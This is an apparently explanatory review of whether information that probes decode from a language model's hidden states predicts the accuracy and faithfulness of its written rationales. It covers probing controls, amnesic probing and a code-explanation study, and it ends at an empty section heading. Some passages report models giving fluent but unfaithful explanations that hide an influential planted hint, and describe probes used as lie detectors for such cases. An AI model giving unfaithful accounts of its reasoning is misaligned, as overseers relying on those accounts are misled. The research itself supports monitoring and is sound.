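# Does information decodable from a language model's rationale predict the quality of what it writes?

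## What is decoded, and what counts as a good explanation

Language models often write out reasons for their answers, which researchers call rationales. Anyone can check a rationale by reading it. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover facts from the numbers the model computes while it processes the text, and the two checks sometimes give different results.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, gave a small language model the code for selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element of a list and swaps it into place. The model correctly tagged the code's running time as O(n²), meaning that it grows with the square of the list's length n. But its explanation of the same code read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time as O(n), or proportional to n. In these experiments, a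 classifier recovered facts such as the running time almost without error from the numerical representations behind the explanations, so the correct answer was decodable even though the explanation was wrong.

The case raises the general question of whether easily recovering a fact from the numbers behind a rationale gives us a reason to expect the rationale to be good. The answer depends on what the classifier recovers, what "good" means, and what kind of prediction we want.

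### From text to hidden states and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. The model starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table that it learned in training. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step gathers information from the vectors at this position and earlier ones, a feed-forward step transforms the result, and the model adds both contributions to what was already there:

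h_new = h_old + attention + feed-forward

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector it has after that layer. This vector typically holds several thousand numbers, and models have anywhere from 30 layers or fewer to 80 or more (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). A token's hidden state can draw on all the text before it but none of the text after it. In the selection-sort case, the explanation comes after the code, so the hidden states of the explanation's words can carry facts about the code, whatever those words are.

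To produce text, the model needs to get from vectors back to tokens. The output head does this. It takes the last layer's hidden state at the most recent token and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A rationale of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds, and each round reduces several thousand numbers to a single token.

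### Probes, and when an accuracy is high

A probe also reads hidden states, but it answers a question that the researcher has chosen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer: one can place it at many points in the network, and it does not disturb what it measures. For a hidden state h the probe computes

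p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per possible label and b is a vector of offsets. Training adjusts W and b so that the right label gets a high probability, and leaves the language model as it was. When there are only two labels, a single row is enough. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this form, p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). With invented numbers: if a hidden state had just two entries, (1.2, −0.4), and the probe had learned w = (2, 1) and b = −1, the score would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the probe would give the property a probability of about 0.73.

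A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers score it on examples left out of training. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for instance, trains probes to predict properties such as the arithmetic operation used in a step of a worked problem, using 80% of the steps for training and the other 20% for testing. Hidden states from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the test examples in the training set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore divides the data by question, so that no probe is tested on a hidden state from a chain it was trained on.

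Whether a test accuracy of 87.8% is high depends on what it is compared with, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common label. A stricter one trains the same probe on the hidden states of a randomised network, and such a probe often does surprisingly well. Belinkov also describes a control, proposed by Hewitt and Liang, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. If the probe can do this, it is memorising, and its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the model.

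In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers, and took the hidden state just before the text first named a wrong candidate. A probe for the model's final answer was right in 22.1% of 353 cases, compared with 18.6% expected from random guessing. The standard error of a guesser's accuracy over 353 cases is √(0.186 × 0.814 / 353), or about 0.021, so the probe was only 1.7 standard errors above chance, short of the three the researchers had decided in advance to require. From the same hidden states, a probe for the candidate about to be named was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. Decodability is specific to a property and a place in the text, so high accuracy for one property does not show that another can be decoded.

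Accuracy also misleads when one label is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 17% of the hidden states from one model had the positive label, so a probe that always predicted the negative label would have been right 83% of the time. Researchers usually use AUROC (or AUC) instead, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

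All of this concerns whether information can be read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that whether the model uses that information is a separate question.

### Averaging over a rationale

A rationale has many tokens, and a probe takes one vector. The common solution is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens in the span:

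z = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

Ananthula and Kumarappan do this with the tokens of the explanation and put a linear classifier on top. They train this classifier, which they call a consistency head, together with the language model, whereas a probe in the strict sense is trained without changing the model. Both measure decodability.

A linear classifier gives the same result whether it scores the mean vector or averages the scores of the individual tokens, since w·z + b equals the mean of the n values w·h_i + b. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines mean pooling as the average of the token scores, which makes it easy to see how much each token contributed. The average alone does not show how the scores are spread across tokens. In a twenty-token rationale, one token with a score of 20 and nineteen with a score of 0 give the same average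 as twenty tokens with a score of 1 each.

Hazenoot and colleagues note that mean pooling dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. It also tracks how widely a signal is spread. They tested this on artificial paragraphs of ten sentences taken from company reports and news, with zero to ten of the sentences about a given topic, such as the environment. Across four models and three topics, the rank correlation between the mean-pooled score and the number of on-topic sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The topic in that test was in the text itself, but the hidden states of a rationale may also carry facts from the code, question or evidence earlier in the input. A high pooled score therefore means that a fact can be recovered from the span as a whole, but the span may not have a sentence that states it.

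### Fluent, accurate, faithful

Suppose a model labels selection sort as O(n²) and gives this rationale: "The function splits the list in half at every step, so it takes quadratic time." In this example, the model based its label on the function's name, and it gives a different label when the function is renamed. The rationale is fluent because it is grammatical and reads like an explanation. It is inaccurate because selection sort does not split the list in half. It is also unfaithful, because a faithful explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer, and this one doesn't mention the function's name.

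An explanation's accuracy is also distinct from its faithfulness. If the same model had written that two nested loops each run over the list, its explanation would be true of the code but unfaithful, because the loops played no part in the label. If a model instead misread the nested loops as two separate ones, answered O(n) for that reason, and said so, its explanation would be faithful but false. A correct answer can also come with an inaccurate explanation, as in the original example, where the label was right but the rationale was wrong.

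*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Much later work relies on this distinction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it gives the judge unfounded confidence.

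Two of their guidelines apply to measuring the quality of a rationale. The first is that people should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. The second is that evaluators should not test faithfulness against human-supplied correct answers, because understanding a model's mistakes matters as much as understanding its successes. Comparing a rationale with a reference text, or with the known running time of the code, therefore measures its accuracy but not its faithfulness.

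Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that explains its decisions by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its decision is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct decisions. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, so an explanation can predict correctness very well without being at all faithful.

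They expected no explanation method to be perfectly faithful and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead, which could vary across models, tasks or inputs. There is still no agreed scale. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanations. Some authors also use "faithful" more loosely. Ananthula and Kumarappan call the selection-sort prose unfaithful because it and the model's tag refer to different algorithms. They show that the prose is fluent and inaccurate, but say they have not shown what computation lay behind the tag.

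### Three senses of "predicts"

Whether decodability predicts quality also depends on what one compares.

A researcher can train some models in a way that makes a fact easy to decode and others without that training, then check whether the models with higher decodability write better explanations. The comparison uses one figure for decodability and one for quality from each model. Ananthula and Kumarappan's code experiments include such a comparison.

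Researchers can instead follow a single model through training, measuring decodability and quality at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved along the way. Almost everything improves during training, so the two can correlate even if they are unrelated. It is more informative to check whether quality starts to rise when decodability does.

One can also collect many outputs from a single finished model and test whether the probe's result on each output distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. This test needs a measure that varies between outputs, either the probe's confidence or whether its prediction was correct, because overall accuracy is a single number for the whole collection. If the probe is correct on every output, its correctness can't distinguish accurate explanations from inaccurate ones.

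Decodability can predict accuracy across models without predicting which of a single model's explanations are accurate. In a hypothetical pair of models, a probe is right 70% of the time on the weaker model, and 40% of that model's explanations are accurate. For the stronger model, the figures are 95% and 80%. Decodability predicts accuracy across this pair. But the stronger model's explanations might be accurate 80% of the time whether the probe is right or wrong, and then someone reading a single explanation would learn nothing from the probe about whether it is accurate.

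The difference matters in practice because researchers already use probes to decide whether to trust written reasoning. Ananthula and Kumarappan warn, based on their result, against treating probe accuracy as evidence of faithful reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) contains a related warning about probes that agree with a finished explanation, since such a probe may only be recovering what the model has just written.

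Auditing requires predictions about individual outputs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) adds or removes evidence in a forecasting question, then compares the shift in the model's stated probability with the shift in a probe's estimate of whether the forecast is correct. Where the written reasoning doesn't mention the evidence, the paper uses the probe as a kind of lie detector. This only makes sense if the probe's reading on a given forecast is informative about that forecast.

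Using probe scores in training requires prediction across models. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses them to filter a model's training examples, with the aim of making its reasoning more faithful. On a set of programming problems, a GPT-4.1 judge that did not see the probe scores rated 73% of the resulting rationales as faithful, compared with 49% for the baseline. But the judge used a written rubric for faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human raters seems to apply to it too.

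## Why readable information may not reach the text

A probe is trained to recover one label, such as a running time, while the output head is trained to predict the next token. Their weights can therefore rely on different parts of the hidden state, so a probe can succeed by using a part that has no effect on the next token.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, build this division into their notation. They treat a model as an encoder h, which turns an input x into a vector, followed by a classifier c, which turns the vector into a prediction:

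ŷ = c(h(x))

A probe replaces c with another function. The probe's accuracy is evidence about h(x), but it does not show what c does with the same vector.

### Two readers of one vector

Suppose a model is explaining some code. It has written "The function makes" and will continue with either "one" (as in "one pass") or "repeated" (as in "repeated passes"). Suppose also that its last-layer hidden state has only two entries, (r, s). The entry r is 1 if the code takes quadratic time and −1 if it takes linear time. The entry s is 1 if the explanation has opened like a typical short summary, as this one has. The hidden state is therefore (1, 1) for quadratic code and (−1, 1) for linear code.

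A probe with weights (4, 0) gives these vectors scores of 4 and −4, or probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 that the code is quadratic. It is right every time. Suppose the output head computes a score of 2s for "one" and −2s for "repeated". Neither score depends on the running time, and "one" gets a probability of 0.98 for both programs.

The head can give r some weight and still score "one" above "repeated" for both quadratic and linear code. If its scores are 2s − 0.5r for "one" and −2s + 0.5r for "repeated", they come to 1.5 and −1.5 for quadratic code, and 2.5 and −2.5 for linear code.

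| | Quadratic code (1, 1) | Linear code (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: probability of "quadratic" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Head that ignores r: probability of "one" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Head with a small weight on r: probability of "one" | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The running time now shifts the probabilities in the right direction, but "one" is still far ahead. A system that always picks the most probable token therefore writes "one" for both programs. If it samples, "repeated" appears about seven times as often for the quadratic code as for the other program, but still in only about 5% of samples. If v is the weight on r, the gap between the two scores for quadratic code is 4 − 2v, so "repeated" becomes the more probable word only when v exceeds 2.

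*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the same threshold in experiments that edit hidden states. If an edit never changes which token scores highest, the text stays exactly the same, even though the probabilities change.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of gap in a real model. When the model gave the wrong one of about 50 candidate answers, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The output head uses the same layer, so no later layer could have lost the answer. The probe had an advantage, though, because it was trained on the correct answers for exactly these trials. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists other information that probes have found in hidden states but that next-token predictions do not contain, including the grammatical structure of a sentence.

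Because the example holds the weights fixed, it doesn't show whether a training loss applied to hidden states can improve the text. The example also places the probe at the last layer. If the probe were at an earlier layer, later layers could still copy the running time into the entry that the head uses. For example, if a feed-forward step replaced s with s − 3r, s would be −2 for quadratic code and 4 for linear code, and even the head that ignores r would choose "repeated" for the quadratic code. Later layers could also cancel r out.

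Attention can carry information from an earlier layer to later tokens, so a fact that doesn't affect the next token may still affect one ten tokens later. The last layer's vectors go only to the output head, so they can affect the text only through the next token. The averaged vector of a whole rationale is even less directly connected to the text, because the output head never receives it.

### Information that was already in the input

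Information theory gives another reason for caution. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is before we look at the representation R. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If two labels are equally likely, H(T) is 1 bit. If R fully determines the label, H(T | R) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

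A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what computation can do to this quantity. For any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Hidden states are a function of the text, so they hold no more information about the label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its hidden states, so the two hold the same amount of information. For example, the code for selection sort determines its running time, so under this assumption the hidden states computed from the code must also contain the running time, even if the model's explanation of it is poor.

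A probe's success must therefore reflect how accessible the information is. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and say that the field needs a rigorous definition, which they do not attempt. Their experiments show that a good probe result may depend little on the model. They compared BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, with word vectors that don't vary with context. They estimated that BERT contained more information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) than the word vectors did in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's largest advantage was 12%, in English.

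Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that depends on who is doing the extracting. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. They therefore fix a family V of allowed predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and measure the uncertainty that the best member of the family leaves:

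H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means no input, and the family V must include predictors that ignore the input. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and a layer of a neural network can similarly make a label easier to recover without adding any information to what the text contained.

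Suppose the two running times in the two-entry example are equally likely. For the family of linear probes, the hidden state has almost 1 bit of usable information about the running time. Another family consists of the second output head, with its probability of "repeated" read as the probability of "quadratic", and predictors that ignore the hidden state. The head gives the right label a probability of 0.047 for quadratic code and 0.993 for linear code, for an average log loss of 2.2 bits. Guessing 50:50 has a log loss of 1 bit, so the best predictor in this family ignores the hidden state, and the usable information is zero.

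Someone who could see the head's exact probabilities could still tell 0.95 from 0.99 and so recover the running time, but a person reading the explanation sees only the chosen word.

### What control tasks test

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built the random-label control that Belinkov describes. In their main case, the real task is to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "run" might get tag 12 wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

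Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's greater ability to memorise could easily account for its 0.1-point gain on the real task. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

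Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe predict the tag.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. They would use the most accurate probe available. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. Each random tag depends only on the word, so a vector that identifies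 the word also determines the tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so labels that take a complicated probe to extract score worse.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether activation patching, which copies a hidden state into another run, will succeed. Patching works more often with hidden states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an AUROC that was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

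These controls test the probe but don't show whether the model uses the information. In the two-entry example, the probe would pass easily because it reads r directly and has no room to memorise a vocabulary, but the output head would still write "one".

### Information that a model encodes without needing it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property that cannot help with its task. The task was natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help separate the answers. They then froze the networks and probed their sentence vectors for tense, using other sentences in which the tense varied. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally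 large sample with mixed tenses.

The probes did almost equally well after either kind of training. For a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, probe accuracy on tense was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, with chance at 50%. Results were similar when the probes predicted whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial word vectors, tense accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense could be useful.

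They also built an artificial task in which the network decides whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. In smaller networks the probe's accuracy fell while task performance held steady, so networks with spare capacity seem more likely to encode information they don't need. Current language models have far larger hidden states than any network in these experiments.

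These networks made a single judgement about each pair, and the researchers had deliberately made the property useless. A general language model probably has some use for a program's running time, for instance when someone asks for it. The experiments show that a probe can be highly accurate even when the network doesn't use the property, but they don't show how often that happens in a model that writes explanations.

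### Removing a property and watching the output

To test more directly whether BERT uses a property, Elazar and colleagues deleted it from the model's hidden states and checked whether the word predictions changed. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed the part of each hidden state that the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-entry example, the procedure would set r to 0, and both output heads would still choose "one".

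Deleting anything from a vector may do damage, so for comparison they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The table gives their results for the last layer, where BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
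| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech clearly mattered. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. Probes also detected phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but removing that information slightly improved the predictions. The results for grammatical relations are harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

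Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance (p = 0.87). With so few properties, the correlation would have had to be about 0.89 or more to reach the usual level of significance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they are direct examples of information that a probe can easily decode but the model does not need for its final prediction.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which explains the high starting accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy in the phrase-boundary tests started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random removal, so BERT may have used the information slightly after all.

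Removing a property from one layer did not always keep it out of later layers. Deleting coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, left probes on subsequent layers only 5.7 to 12.7 points below their normal accuracy. Deleting it in the second half of the network left them 16.6 to 46.4 points below. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can apparently rebuild the property from what remains.

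The exact losses in the table also depend partly on how the property was removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested two alternatives and found that both removed the target property more completely than the original method and distorted the rest of the vector less. Researchers can also use steering, which pushes hidden states towards a chosen label instead of deleting a property.

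### Probes that track something else

A probe may also be accurate without measuring its intended property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which could succeed because the hidden state identifies the word. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that accuracy may not reveal this problem. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the others, so both probes rank the reviews correctly by service and have an AUROC of 1. But only the second probe's output changes when someone rewrites praise for the food as criticism.

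Klein trained many linear probes on averaged hidden states from two models, using data in which the target attribute agreed with an irrelevant one 90% of the time. Some probes with statistically equivalent accuracy differed greatly in how much the irrelevant attribute moved their scores. In one model, editing only the food comments moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service, depending on the probe. For probes that separated surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the distance between the occupations. More accurate probes were sometimes more sensitive to the irrelevant attribute and sometimes less.

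The training data caused most of the systematic shift, which mostly disappeared when the two attributes were unrelated in training. A running-time probe could have the same weakness if most of the quadratic programs in its training set were sorting functions, because it could then score well by detecting sorting. Klein's tests change the input and observe the probe, so they show what a score tracks in the text. They don't show whether the model uses the same information in its output.

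Eftekharizadeh's experiments tested whether the explanations models give after answering mention information that influenced their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the sentence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

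The explanation might still have drawn on the expert's opinion without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the hidden states that encoded which option the expert had named. In the strongest case, the direction accounted for 95% of the variance, and editing the hidden states along it had a larger effect than editing along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer represented the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Many studies would count the first two results as evidence that the model used the expert's opinion.

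Eftekharizadeh concludes that only the part of any such effect that exceeds a control of this kind should count, and that the compared edits should be similar in size. By this standard, there was no adequate evidence that the three main models' explanations used the expert's opinion. The fourth model passed on one measure, but its edits differed in size. Failing this test means only that the tested pathway is "not established", since the information could have reached the explanation in another way.

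### When a probe fails

A linear probe can also fail when the hidden state does contain the information. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y, each either 1 or −1, and the code runs in quadratic time when they have the same sign. The product xy is then 1 for quadratic code and −1 otherwise. But a linear probe has to separate (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with a straight line, and no line classifies more than three of the four correctly. A later feed-forward layer could compute the product, so the model might use information that a linear probe cannot recover from this hidden state.

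*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, in Xu and colleagues' terms, that a highly non-linear encoding may contain a lot of information but little that a given family of predictors can use. Real models seem to encode some information this way. When Hewitt and Liang used probes to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically, a small neural network reached 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe. The network was also much better at memorising, but networks remained more accurate after tuning to limit memorisation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes later work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

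*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives two possible explanations for low probe accuracy. The model may not have captured the information, or the information may not be linearly accessible. Similar explanations apply to the puzzle experiment by Han, Kim and Jeon, whose probe for the final answer barely beat chance. The model may not have determined the answer at that point in the reasoning, or the answer may have been present in a form the probe could not use.

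Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can mean more than a positive one, and Elazar and colleagues argue that a model cannot use information that a probe decodes no better than chance. This holds only if the probe can extract everything that the rest of the model can. At an early layer, a linear probe can extract much less than the many non-linear layers above it.

A linear probe is more comparable to the model's own computation at the last layer, because the output head is linear too. The head's choice between two given tokens depends on which side of a line the hidden state falls, so if no linear probe can recover the running time there, a choice between "one" and "repeated" cannot reliably express it. But the model can choose among more than two words. For a hidden state (x, y), the head could score "repeated" as x + y, "nested" as −x − y, "one" as x − y and "single"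 as −x + y. These words would score highest at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) respectively, so the head would pick a suitable word in all four cases, while a linear probe for the running time would still get at least one wrong.

Accurate text does imply decodability in a weaker sense. If a model's explanations always state the running time correctly, anyone can recover it by reading them. Pimentel and colleagues assume that the hidden states contain all the information in the text. If so, some function of the hidden states gives the running time, but it may not be a linear function of their average.

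## Code explanations from models trained to make claims decodable

Accurate text implies a weak kind of decodability. In a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ananthula and Kumarappan tested whether decodability also implies accurate text. They trained language models so that a linear classifier could recover facts about a program from the hidden states of the models' explanations of it, then checked whether the explanations got those facts right.

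The classifier's average accuracy was 98.6% with this training and 28.6% without it, but the explanations were wrong in both cases. This result is hard to interpret because the training data paired each program with an explanation that did not match it.

### The training sequence and its loss

Each training example is a sequence containing a problem x, a rationale r and a claim c, with marker tokens between them. In the code experiment, x is a short program, r is a few sentences about it, and c is a set of tags such as "time O(n²)". A verifier supplies the correct value of each claim, y = V(x). For code, the templates that generated the programs also supplied these values. The verifiers in Ananthula and Kumarappan's other experiments include a proof checker and a Go engine.

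The method averages the hidden states between the marker that opens the rationale and the marker that opens the claim. The consistency head then applies the same formula as a linear probe to the average, z:

ŷ = softmax(Wz + b)

Most of the results below use GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has hidden states with 768 entries. A head that chooses among six running times therefore has 6 × 768 = 4,608 weights, plus six offsets. Each of the twelve claims about a program has its own head.

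Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

- L_LM is the usual loss for a language model. For each token in the training text, it takes −log of the probability that the model gave to that token, and averages the results.
- L_claim is an additional penalty for errors in the claim. Only some of the experiments use it.
- L_cons is −log of the probability that the consistency head gives to the verifier's label.

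The two λs are weights the researcher chooses. If the head gives the right label a probability of 0.8, L_cons is 0.22. It adds 0.22 to the total when λ_cons is 1, and 2.2 when λ_cons is 10. The code experiments used a weight of 1 except where the researchers varied it.

L_cons updates the model's layers as well as the head, so training can change the hidden states until a linear layer can recover the claim from their average. No term in the sum compares the words of the explanation with the verifier's label. Only L_LM scores those words, and it trains the model to predict whatever explanation the training data contain.

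### Twelve claims about each program

Ananthula and Kumarappan sampled from 60 templates to make 3,000 training examples and 500 validation examples. They trained a small GPT-2-style model for 20 passes through the training data. The table lists the twelve claims and how often the heads predicted each one correctly at the end of training, which they call "coupling".

| Claim | Possible values | With consistency loss (%) | Without (%) |
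|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 6 | 98.6 | 19.8 |
| Memory use | 4 | 98.2 | 41.6 |
| Best-case running time | 6 | 98.4 | 10.6 |
| Class of algorithm | 7 | 99.0 | 13.4 |
| Loop structure | 6 | 97.6 | 25.6 |
| Key operation (comparison, arithmetic, hashing etc.) | 7 | 99.8 | 9.6 |
| Access pattern | 5 | 97.8 | 9.2 |
| Auxiliary data structures | 7 | 97.2 | 21.6 |
| Whether the program changes its input | 2 | 98.8 | 77.4 |
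| Correctness status | 5 | 99.2 | 38.8 |
| Handling of empty input | 3 | 100.0 | 53.0 |
| Handling of duplicates | 4 | 98.6 | 23.0 |
| Average | | 98.6 | 28.6 |

The right-hand column may reveal little about the model. L_cons is the only loss that trains the heads, so without it they keep their random starting weights unless someone trains them separately. Ananthula and Kumarappan don't say they did. Uniform guessing would be right 22% of the time on average, which is not far below 28.6%. Ananthula and Kumarappan also trained heads on random labels, and these reached 56.2%, probably because they can still learn which values are common.

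A fairer comparison would include ordinary probes trained on the finished model that never had the consistency loss, because its hidden states might contain most of the claims in an accessible form. Decodability was high in the model trained with that loss, but we don't know whether it was low in the model trained without it.

The same problem affects one of Ananthula and Kumarappan's smaller conclusions, that the loss helps most with fine-grained claims, such as the class of algorithm, and least with binary ones, such as whether the program changes its input. An untrained head would produce much of this pattern, because a random guess among seven values is right less often than one between two.

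The 98.6% may also be easier to achieve than it looks. Each template appears about 50 times in the training set and determines all twelve claims. If the validation examples come from the same 60 templates, a head can succeed by recognising the template, without needing any analysis of the program's loops. The accuracies in the table are all between 97.2% and 100%, as we would expect if the heads recognised templates.

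The swap test checks whether a head's prediction depends on the code or the explanation. The researcher replaces the explanation with one that has a different label and checks which label the prediction matches. For example, the researcher might put an explanation of linear search, which takes O(n) time, after the code for selection sort, which takes O(n²). If the head's prediction changes from O(n²) to O(n), it depends on the explanation.

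The swap score was 0.978 with the consistency loss and −0.033 without it. A score of 1 means the predictions always followed the inserted explanation. Since the score can be negative, it is presumably a difference between two rates, such as how often the prediction matches the new label and how often it matches the old one. Heads trained on random labels scored −0.022, so their 56.2% accuracy did not come from using the explanation's content.

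In another variant, the heads averaged the hidden states of the claim tokens instead of the explanation tokens. Coupling was 59.5% and the swap score was 0.122. A simpler experiment used only three claims (running time, memory use and correctness). Its coupling was 100% and its swap score was 1 with the loss, compared with 17.5% and 0.05 without it.

### What the models wrote

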